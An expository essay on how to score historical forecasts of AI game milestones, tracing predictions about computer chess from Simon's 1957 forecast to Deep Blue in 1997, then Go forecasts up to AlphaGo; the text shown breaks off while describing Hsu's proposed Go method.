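# Forecasts of AI Milestones in Games, from Chess to Diplomacy, and What They Show About Predicting Social and Strategic Ability

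## What a game forecast claims and how to score it

Game forecasts are predictions of when a computer program will reach a milestone, a stated level of play such as beating the world champion in a match. People have made them since at least 1957, when Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, predicted in a talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Later forecasts covered Go, poker, bridge, the video game StarCraft and the board game Diplomacy. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be checked against game results, which is unusual for AI predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predicted dates for human-level AI and noted that most experts who make such predictions get no feedback, because such a machine has never existed.

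Chess and Go mainly test calculation, since both players see the whole board and the better one reads further ahead or judges positions more accurately. A poker player has to act without seeing the opponent's cards, and a Diplomacy player has to get rivals to believe a promise. If forecasters misjudged hidden information and persuasion more than calculation, forecasts of how well AI will negotiate or persuade should have wider error bars than forecasts of how well it will calculate. Otherwise, forecasts of social skill need no extra allowance for error.

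### Sorting the games

Three features of a game matter for this question: whether it hides information, how many sides it has, and whether the players talk. Every player sees the whole position in a game of perfect information, while players in a game of hidden information know things their opponents do not.

| Game | What a player cannot see | Sides | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nothing | 2 | None |
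| Go | Nothing | 2 | None |
| Poker | Opponents' cards | 2 or more | None in computer matches |
| Bridge | Other players' cards | 2 pairs | Coded bids only |
| StarCraft | Unscouted parts of the map | Usually 2 | None |
| Diplomacy | Rivals' orders and private messages | 7 | Free private negotiation |
| Werewolf | Other players' roles | 2 teams | Open discussion |

The rows for chess, poker and Werewolf follow *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where language models play one another. Werewolf is a social deduction game. In the platform's version, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to find them by talking and voting.

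Diplomacy is harder to classify. Seven players move units around a map of Europe that all of them can see, and there are no dice. But *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them together, so each has to guess what the others will do. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) therefore treats it as an imperfect-information game, in which a good player may need to randomise to stay unpredictable. Both papers study the version without negotiation. In full-press Diplomacy, the players also negotiate in private before each set of orders, so England's promises to France are hidden from Germany.

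In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can aim for an equilibrium strategy, a way of playing from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such a strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent. That guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, which has seven players. A player can hardly win without help from rivals, although only one player can win outright, so a program has to account for how the particular people in the game will treat it.

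Two parts of "social" skill, handling hidden information and talking with other players, can be tested separately. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) sorts 22 games by information and by communication. They include Skull, a bluffing game with hidden tiles and no talk, and Survivor, which has talk and alliances but no secrets in its rules. Ten language models ranked in nearly the same order in hidden-role games as in open alliance games (a correlation of 0.88). Their order was different in bluffing games, where a small version of Google's Gemma 3 came third and a version several times larger came last. Ten models are not many, and the alliance family contains only two games, but the result is a reason to score poker forecasts and Diplomacy forecasts separately. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by rating the skills each game requires,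 with separate scales for uncertainty, reading other minds and language.

Both games in the table with free talk also have hidden information and at least seven players. If forecasts about them went wrong in some distinctive way, we could not tell from these seven games alone which feature was responsible.

### What each kind of forecast commits its author to

An offhand quotation commits its author to very little. Armstrong and Sotala had to turn phrases like "within thirty years" and "during this century" into single years. By rule, they took the midpoint of a range or the median forecast, the year by which the author gave the event a 50% chance. The resulting dates depend partly on the judgment of the person doing the coding. "Within ten years", for example, might be a best guess, or it might be an outer limit from someone who privately expects the event in six. Scoring the outer limit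 as a median makes the forecaster seem to have expected the event later than he did.

A bet is more definite, since it needs a written condition and someone to take the other side, but it only bounds the bettor's belief. A person who takes an even-money bet that no program will beat her before 2000 presumably puts the chance of losing below one half, but she has not said when she expects to lose. A bookmaker's odds narrow this to an approximate probability, usually for one match in the near future.

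A show of hands can include everyone in the room, even people who would never have volunteered a prediction. If 30 of 40 researchers raise their hands for "before 2010", most of the group thinks that more likely than not. The vote doesn't show whether they think it 55% or 95% likely, and each of them can see how their neighbours vote.

A survey isolates each forecast and can ask for probabilities. The usual summary is the median answer, which doesn't show how much the answers differ. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, reports modest evidence that wording also affects the answers, and that people give later dates when asked "how likely is this by 2030?" than when asked "by what year is this 50% likely?".

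Forecasting platforms require the most detail from forecasters. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' numerical predictions, a question about a date comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Users supply a probability distribution over possible dates and can revise it later, so anyone scoring the forecasts has to choose which version to score. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used the forecast that stood a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, because the answer is often obvious near the end.

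Trend extrapolation is a method that can be used to make a forecast in any of these formats. If the best program is 400 rating points below the champion and gains 40 points a year, it should catch up in ten years. If the gain turns out to be 50 points a year, the estimate drops to eight years, and everyone can see that the forecast is wrong well before its date arrives. The weakness is that forecasters who use it assume nothing new is needed. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", where progress comes from accumulated work, from "insight", where it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and they accept trend arguments only where the forecaster has shown that grind is enough.

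Some evidence suggests that a forecast's method affects its accuracy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made ten or more years ahead on subjects from population to space technology. Of the forecasts based on quantitative trends, 48% came close enough to count as successes, compared with 16% of those based on expert judgment. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, though, so the gap may reflect that report as much as expert judgment in general. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, had earlier tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy, in the statistical sense.

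### Scoring a date

Suppose that in 1990 a researcher gives the year 2000 as the median forecast for some title, and a program wins it in 2005. The signed error is the actual date minus the forecast date:

2005 − 2000 = +5 years.

A plus sign means that the forecast was too early and a minus sign that it was too late. Mullins uses the same convention.

Five years is a bad miss on a forecast made five years ahead and a small one on a forecast made fifty years ahead. The wait ratio corrects for this by dividing the forecast wait by the actual wait:

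(2000 − 1990) / (2005 − 1990) = 10 / 15 = 0.67.

A wait ratio below 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio above 1 means it was too late. Mullins's test for success also judges the error relative to the forecast wait. A forecast passes if it is off by no more than 30% of that wait, so one made in 1990 for 2000 passes if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. This corresponds to wait ratios from 0.77 to 1.43.

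The ratio is between 0 and 1 for forecasts that were too early but can be any number above 1 for forecasts that were too late, so an ordinary average gives late forecasts more weight. For example, a forecast of half the true wait (0.5) and a forecast of double the true wait (2) average 1.25, which suggests a bias toward late forecasts even though the two errors cancel. The geometric mean, √(0.5 × 2) = 1, correctly shows no bias. The ratio can also become very large when the event is near, so someone who says "ten years" one year before it happens scores 10.

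### Scoring a probability

Betting odds must first be converted to probabilities. If a bookmaker quotes *a* to *b* against an event, a stake of *b* wins *a*, and the bet breaks even on average when the event has probability *b* / (*a* + *b*). Odds of 3 to 1 against the machine imply 1/4, or 25%. Bookmakers also build in a margin, so the implied probabilities add up to more than 100%. If the same bookmaker quotes 1 to 4 against the human, which implies 4/5, or 80%, the total is 105%. Dividing each figure by 1.05 to remove the margin gives about 24% for the machine and 76% for the human.

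The Brier score then measures how close probabilities came to what happened. Count an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, square the gap between that number and the stated probability, and average over all the forecasts. A forecaster who gives 80%, 60% and 10% to three events, of which only the 80% one happens, earns

(0.2² + 0.6² + 0.1²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.137.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should not expect to score zero on uncertain events. If events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, the expected score on them is 0.21. In Dillon's results, the Metaculus community scored 0.2027 on 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments. That is not far below 0.25, but it is almost the same as the 0.2032 that perfectly calibrated users with the same degree of doubt would have expected.

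Despite that apparent match, the forecasters expected too many developments. Their median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. A Brier score can't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little, because it squares the errors. It also depends on how difficult the questions are. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that forecasters in data-rich fields such as sport and weather might score better simply because their questions are easier. A better score on poker than on Diplomacy would therefore not by itself prove that people understood poker better.

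### Milestones that are still open

Some milestones have not been reached, so we know only the minimum actual wait and can calculate only an upper limit on the wait ratio. A forecast made in 2016 for 2021 and still unfulfilled in 2026 has a ratio below 5/10, or 0.5, and that limit falls each year the milestone is not reached. If the forecast had been for 2036, the ratio would be below 2, which doesn't yet show whether the forecast was too early or too late.

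Dropping milestones that have not yet been reached biases the result. Suppose four milestones are each forecast to take ten years, and they actually take 5, 10, 20 and 40. After twelve years, only the first two have been reached. Their ratios of forecast to actual wait are 2 and 1, so the forecasts look too long. The ratios for all four are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with a geometric mean of about 0.7, so the forecasts were too short on average.

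Dillon ran into this problem with 41 Metaculus questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast, which on its own suggests that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected. Dillon then checked how many of all 41 the community had expected to resolve by then. The community had given eleven questions at least a 25% chance, and those probabilities added up to at least 5.75 expected resolutions, but only four of the eleven had resolved. By this measure the forecasts were slightly too early, though Dillon did not rely on the result because the numbers were small and one overdue question arguably should have resolved.

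The bias would affect some games more than others. Recent forecasts have had less time to come true, so if the forecasts about games that involve talking are mostly recent, leaving out open outcomes would make AI's progress in those games look better than it is. An outcome can also be open because nobody tried the task. Dillon found cases where performance had not improved as expected, apparently for that reason. In those cases, the forecasters may have judged the technology correctly but overestimated interest in it.

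### One forecast, several dates

The forecast "A computer will beat the champion by 2000" doesn't specify what counts as beating the champion. Suppose someone makes it in 1990, and a program takes a single game from the champion in 1996, wins a short match in 1999, and wins a full match on the champion's own terms in 2004. The wait ratio (the forecast wait divided by the actual wait) is 1.67, 1.11 or 0.71, so the forecast was too late if either of the first two events counts and too early if only the third does. Open Philanthropy gives a real example from 1964, a forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

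Poker forecasts can have the same problem, since a program might master the two-player game long before the six-player one. A scorer can avoid this by deciding from the forecaster's own words which event was meant before looking up the dates, and by scoring both readings if the words allow two.

### Quotations that survive

The forecasts easiest to find are the ones people enjoyed repeating. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions back to their sources and found that the evidence for some of the most famous is weak. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". John McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" was less entertaining and harder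 to fault, and hardly anyone repeats it. Most early papers in the field gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than enthusiasts did.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes another way a collection of forecasts can come to overrepresent optimists. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early database of predictions recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a forecast but left out Kapor's "no" because it didn't give a date.

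Selection can also bias the record in the other direction. AI Impacts observes that people tend to publish what will surprise others. A forecast of "never" is as surprising as one of "next year". If one game is remembered for a rash "soon" and another for a rash "never", their forecasters may seem further apart than they were. Surveys, platforms and shows of hands have less of this bias because they also count unsurprising answers. For human-level AI, AI Impacts puts the gap between public statements and surveys at less than a decade. A bias of that size is tolerable for an event decades away, but the whole wait for a game milestone may be ten years, and then even half that bias can determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

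## Chess, 1957 to 1997: early optimism, then accurate trend forecasts

Chess has the longest forecasting record of any game. Its milestone came on 11 May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. The first well-known forecast of a computer champion was thirty years too early. By the mid-1980s forecasters could plot how fast programs were improving, and some predicted the date of the win to within about three years.

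### Ten years from 1957

Herbert Simon predicted on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

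The blog Conversable Economist reprints the evidence Simon offered. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. Others designed small electric motors, composed music or played fair checkers, and several could handle "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned that successful examples were still very few, but he concluded that researchers had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, which uses rules of thumb where no exact procedure is practical.

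Simon was extrapolating from progress in AI generally to one very demanding task. His argument didn't use any measure of how well a machine played chess or how quickly it was getting better. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman et al., 1990), programmers could not get a machine even to follow the rules of chess until 1958.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. His *Letter to the Editor* offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell replied in another *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summarizing his charges against them as incorrectness, irresponsibility and sensationalism. Bellman was right about the date, since the forecast wait was ten years and the actual wait was forty, a wait ratio of 0.25.

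Simon never fully conceded that his forecast had failed. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that he acknowledged being off by a factor of four. But when the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a citation, Simon added that he thought the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That defence works only if he had predicted success eventually, without a date. He had said ten years, and the reasons he gave in 1957 would have supported twenty or fifty equally well.

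### The Levy bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy then offered to bet £500, worth $1,250 at the time, and that their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

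Levy was earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls that they shook hands on the bet and wrote nothing down. He would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. Seymour Papert of MIT joined later for £250. Papert first proposed a five-year bet, but Levy declined because he thought it unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, added another £250, and Michie doubled his own share, bringing the total to £1,250. So several well-informed people in AI risked their own money on the view that a program had at least an even chance of beating Levy within ten years.

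Levy defended the bet in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program and the strongest he could have faced. He had noticed that programs calculated short tactical sequences well but nothing beyond a certain number of moves, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later. This approach nearly lost him the first game, which he drew from a bad position, but he won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical play as an experiment and lost. He returned to quiet play in the fifth and won, taking the match 3½–1½.

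McCarthy paid, and wrote that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet, but the progress had come from programs that examined huge numbers of positions, a method he considered unintelligent. Levy then won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989. McCarthy had allowed ten years for a program to beat Levy, and it took twenty-one, a wait ratio of 0.48. Papert's forecast of five years gives a ratio of about 0.25, the same as Simon's.

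Levy won his bets, but his longer-term forecasts were much less accurate. In 1973 he wrote that he was tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century. He said an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". In a 1979 interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was certain that a computer would one day be champion. A 1974 game in Stockholm had begun to change his mind, when a program gave up a piece for a positional advantage just after he had told the audience that it wouldn't.

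Levy's 1973 forecast was correct if "title" is read literally, because the World Chess Federation did not give titles to machines. Judged by playing strength, it was wrong by about a decade. By the summer of 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 tournament games against International Masters.

### Why chess became predictable

Programs like Chess 4.7 look ahead. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a chosen depth, measured in plies (a ply is one turn by one side). At the end of each sequence, an evaluation function turns the position into a number by counting the pieces and adjusting for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the program will always pick the move with the highest number and the opponent the move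 with the lowest.

The number of positions in an exhaustive search grows exponentially with depth. With about 38 legal moves in a typical position, searching eight plies reaches 38⁸, or roughly 4.3 trillion, final positions. Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second, would have needed about 67 days to choose one move this way.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of that work. Regan gives roughly this example in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth 3 against best play. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines would leave the program with only 2. The opponent may have a stronger reply but will not choose a weaker one, so B is worth at most 2. Because A already guarantees 3, a value called alpha, the program can drop B without examining the other replies.

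Beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent. If the opponent could have held the program to a score of 6 by playing a different move one turn earlier, then beta is 6. Once the program finds a move worth 7 in the current position, it can stop searching there too, because a sensible opponent would not have allowed that position.

Neither cutoff changes the minimax value. If the program tries the strongest moves first, the number of positions falls to about the square root of the original, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 38. Searching eight plies then means examining 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, positions, which Deep Thought could do in a little over two seconds.

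Programmers in the 1970s found that each additional ply added about 200 rating points. Chess ratings are designed so that the gap between two players gives the share of points each should score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. Searching one ply deeper takes six times as much computing, so a machine six times faster can search an extra ply and should gain about 200 points without any new ideas in its design. If speed doubles every eighteen months, a sixfold increase takes just under four years, so the machine's rating should rise by about 50 points a year.

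The actual ratings rose at close to that rate. *Computers and Chess*, a history on the site Chess.com, gives MacHack VI a rating of 1243 after its first tournament in 1966. Hsu and colleagues report that the Northwestern program passed 2000 in 1979, the machine Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990. They put Kasparov's record rating at about 2900 on the same scale. A straight line through the 1979 and 1983 figures rises 50 points a year and reaches 2900 in 1997. If the line starts from the 1966 figure instead, it is slightly steeper and reaches 2900 in 1995.

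That exercise relies a little on hindsight, because nobody in 1983 knew how high Kasparov's rating would go. Still, it shows why chess suited trend extrapolation. Ratings measured progress, and computers were getting faster whether or not anyone understood chess better. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, progress had come to depend on grind rather than insight.

### The forecasts of 1982 and 1984

Forecasters still disagreed about when a computer would become world champion. By a commonly repeated account of the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who helped organise the event, said it would take five years. Michael Valvo, an International Master, said ten, and Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, said fifteen. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Belle, said more than twenty, and others said it would never happen.

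The table scores the forecasts against two possible dates for when machines surpassed the best human at chess. Deep Blue won one short match in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* cites Swedish records in which the best machine's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006.

| Forecaster | Implied year | Error against 1997 | Wait ratio, 1997 | Wait ratio, 2006 |
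|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 1987 | +10 years | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Valvo | 1992 | +5 years | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| The Spracklens | 1997 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Thompson | After 2002 | More than 5 years too late | Above 1.33 | Above 0.83 |
| Others | Never | Wrong | None | None |

The Spracklens were exactly right about the match. If the question was when machines would become the stronger players, Thompson may have been closest.

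Few people had done more than Thompson to create the trend, but his caution seems to have come from a belief that it was about to stop. In a newsgroup post, *John McCarthy and computer chess*, mclure (1981) reported Thompson's view that brute force, the strategy of searching everything as deeply as possible, might recently have reached its limit. A month later, in *Limitations of brute-force programs*, jim (1981) put the theoretical limit for his own program at about 13 plies and mentioned a figure of 11 from Thompson. By 1990 Hsu's team was designing a machine to search 14 or 15. Extrapolating the trend meant assuming that no such limit was near, which was open to serious doubt in 1981.

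In 1984, a panel at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, thirteen years before one did, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The disagreement can't be scored for accuracy because it included no dates, but it shows that "never" was still a respectable answer among specialists while computers' ratings climbed.

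### Did Levy name 1997?

Levy made the best-known successful forecast in this record. *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986) appeared in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. In a later oral history, he explained that he had plotted programs' performance ratings from events against strong humans by year and fitted a straight line. The line, he said, pointed to a match win over the world champion in 1997, and he was pleased that the prediction had been "spot on". He repeated the claim in a 2016 HuffPost UK article, *The Games Computers Play*, where he also admitted that his forecast of about 2035 for Go had failed.

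An older source, the newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), conflicts with this. In March 1993, Jay Whitley used the thread to summarise the first chapter of a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn. According to Whitley, Levy had extrapolated ratings from 1967 to 1985, and the projected year on the graph was 1994.

The earlier date deserves more trust, because Whitley was writing four years before the outcome was known and used Levy's own book as his source, while Levy's statements in favour of 1997 come from after the event. The article may have contained two dates, one for reaching champion level and one for winning a match. The earlier date is still a good forecast, since it was three years too early for an event eleven years away.

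Levy himself did not believe it. The same book records a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton about when a program would be able to defeat the human champion. Levy answered 2014. Even in 1997 he did not expect Deep Blue to win because, he said, years of overly optimistic predictions had conditioned him.

### The last decade

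The respondents to the Edmonton survey did well as a group. Whitley read their median forecast as about 2000, three years late, while the average among those who gave a date was 2005. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team predicted 1994, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, predicted 2000.

People who built or sold chess machines tended to predict earlier dates. Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) reported that Hans Berliner, whose machine Hitech was Deep Thought's main rival, expected computers to outplay the world champion within four years. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that their next machine might beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992".

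Hyatt revised his forecast in the opposite direction, telling the newsgroup in 1993 that he now suspected a program would beat the champion between 2010 and 2020. His reason was that programs could not judge whether an isolated pawn advancing toward promotion would win the game or become a burden, because the answer lay beyond the depth they could search. He was right about this weakness but wrong to think that a program had to overcome it before it could beat the champion.

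| Forecast | Made | Implied year | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's line, per the 1991 book | 1986 | 1994 | 0.73 |
| Levy's line, as he recalled it | 1986 | 1997 | 1.00 |
| Berliner | 1989 | 1993 | 0.50 |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 0.63 |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | About 2000 | 1.38 |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | 2014 | 3.13 |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | 1992 at the earliest | 0.29 |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2015 (midpoint) | 5.50 |

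Kasparov was among those who predicted that computers would never beat the best human players. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. In a 1989 interview, translated from the French in Winter's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" But he was becoming less confident about other grandmasters. After beating Deep Thought twice that October, he predicted that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). When Hsu's team told him about a machine searching a billion positions a second, he said it might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

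Some strong players did expect machines to catch up. Winter quotes Bobby Fischer as saying in 1968 that he expected a computer to become champion eventually, since this could hardly be harder than putting a man on the moon. In a Moscow television discussion in 1963, Yuri Averbakh predicted that machines would take about 35 years to compete with masters and grandmasters. Deep Thought did so in 25.

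### How Deep Blue won, and how close the date was

Hsu's team made a more detailed argument than Levy did. They planned for their next machine to be 1,000 times faster. Each extra ply of search requires six times the speed, so the machine would search nearly four plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, that is close to the 800 points they projected, which would raise the machine from about 2600 to 3400, 500 points above Kasparov.

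The actual machine came later and was slower than projected. IBM had hired most of the team, and Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, winning the opening game but losing the match 4–2. The version that won in 1997 used 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). That was about 270 times Deep Thought's speed, enough to search three plies deeper. By the rule of 200 rating points per ply, it should have played at roughly 3200 and scored about five points out of six against Kasparov, but it scored three and a half.

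Six games is a small sample, but the 1996 result is consistent with it, so the rule probably overstated how much an extra ply of search helped at the top level. This may be why the simpler method did better. A trend line fitted to past results already reflects any diminishing returns up to that point, and it does not depend on one laboratory finishing its hardware on time.

In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Simon and Toshinori Munakata note that Deep Blue only doubled its speed between the 1996 and 1997 matches, which adds a fraction of a ply to its search depth. They credit most of the improvement to chess knowledge: a larger library of openings, better evaluation, and the ability to weigh features differently in different kinds of position. Simon had argued for forty years that knowledge mattered more than raw search, so he had reason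 to favor this conclusion, but the small gain from doubling the speed supports it.

The match could easily have gone the other way. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Levy (1997), in an article comparing two decades of predictions with the result, says Kasparov assumed that the machine would have seen the drawing move and prevented it. With a draw there and the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3. In the last game, Kasparov played two well-known opening moves in the wrong order and lost in 19 moves. Levy thought Kasparov was still slightly the better player and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four. A forecast of 1997 was therefore partly lucky and hardly better than a forecast of 2000.

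### The other forecast

Many of the people who disagreed about when a machine would play chess like a champion agreed that such a machine would be intelligent in a much broader way. Claude Shannon, who laid out the design of chess programs in 1950, hoped the problem would serve as a "wedge" into more significant ones. As late as 1984, Levy wrote in *The intelligent gamer* that outthinking a strong human at chess would take mankind further towards a totally artificial intellect. Kasparov made the strongest claim after his 1989 win, when he said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He thought that was impossible, and so concluded that a computer could not beat the world champion.

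Kasparov's argument was valid, but its first premise was false. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 but could do none of the other things on his list. Simon and Munakata wrote that August that computers remained far behind people in complex everyday environments. Hsu's team had anticipated this in 1990, when they described a machine that reached the same ends as human thought by different means.

This mistake helps explain errors in both directions. Simon expected a computer champion by 1967 because he believed general problem solving was close, while Kasparov expected never to lose because he believed a machine would never have human intuition and imagination. Levy's 1986 line was more accurate than either forecast because it did not depend on a view about intelligence.

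## Go, 1997 to 2017: forecasts that came out too late

After Deep Blue's win in 1997, people who thought chess was too narrow a test of intelligence pointed to Go, a board game at which programs were still weak. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to enclose more of the board than the other and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. Like chess, Go is a game of perfect information. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, 4–1. A newer version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Most people who had forecast a date expected it to take much longer.

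### From a hundred years to ten

In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, told a New York Times writer that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". In a 2016 article reprinted by Deccan Herald, the writer recalled that this had been the prevailing wisdom. Hut's evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That showed how weak the programs were, but not how fast they were improving. After AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Hut wrote that he had been "way off".

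David Levy, who had earlier made forecasts about chess, was less pessimistic. He recalls in HuffPost UK that he correctly predicted no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. From then on, he repeatedly said that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, expected a world-champion Go machine much sooner. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that engineers could build one within ten years, using the same brute force that had won at chess.

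Two forecasts from 2014 put a program's victory over the best human Go players about a decade away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or rank, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In March 2014 Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, beat a top professional who had given it a head start of four stones. A reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start, and he answered, "I think maybe ten years," but added that he did not like to make predictions (Levinovitz 2014, *The Mystery of Go*). Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic.

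| Forecaster | Made | Implied year | Wait ratio, Lee match (2016) | Wait ratio, Ke match (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | From about 1994 | 2035 | 1.86 | 1.78 |
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 | 5.26 | 5.00 |
| Hsu | 2007 | 2017 at the latest | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 5.00 | 3.33 |

Levy's ratio makes him look more accurate than he was because it counts from 1994. He kept giving the same date, 2035, and a forecast made in 2010 has a ratio of 4.2 against the Lee match. Coulom's ratio depends on which win he meant. If he meant a win over any professional, the wait was only nineteen months, until AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and his ratio rises to about 6.

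It is hard to know how many experts shared these views. Victoria Krakovna told the Future of Life Institute, in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), that many had not expected AI to master Go within the next decade. But Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in a February 2016 essay that nobody had polled experts rigorously and that the quoted pessimists were cherry-picked. A year earlier he had asked Michael Bowling, a computer poker specialist, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling had said five years at most.

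### Hsu's date and Hsu's method

Hsu faced two difficulties that chess programmers had not. A Go player has 200 or more moves to choose from, compared with about 38 in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. A Go program also can't evaluate a position by counting stones, because some of them may eventually be captured. Checking whether one group will survive can take a separate search of up to a million positions.

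Hsu planned to handle the first difficulty by pruning. Alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs also use, would cut 200 choices to the equivalent of about 14. Null-move pruning would cut them further by abandoning a line if a player would still be well ahead after passing a turn. Hsu estimated that the two together would reduce the choices to about 3.8, the fourth root of 200. A 12-ply search would then examine roughly 200³, or 8 million, positions, which Deep Blue's hardware could have managed.

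Hsu counted on faster hardware to overcome the second difficulty. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, using 480 such chips would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten more years of improvement in chip technology would multiply it by 100 again. That would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, enough to run the extra searches. He also hoped to save computation by reusing the results of local battles unaffected by moves elsewhere on the board.

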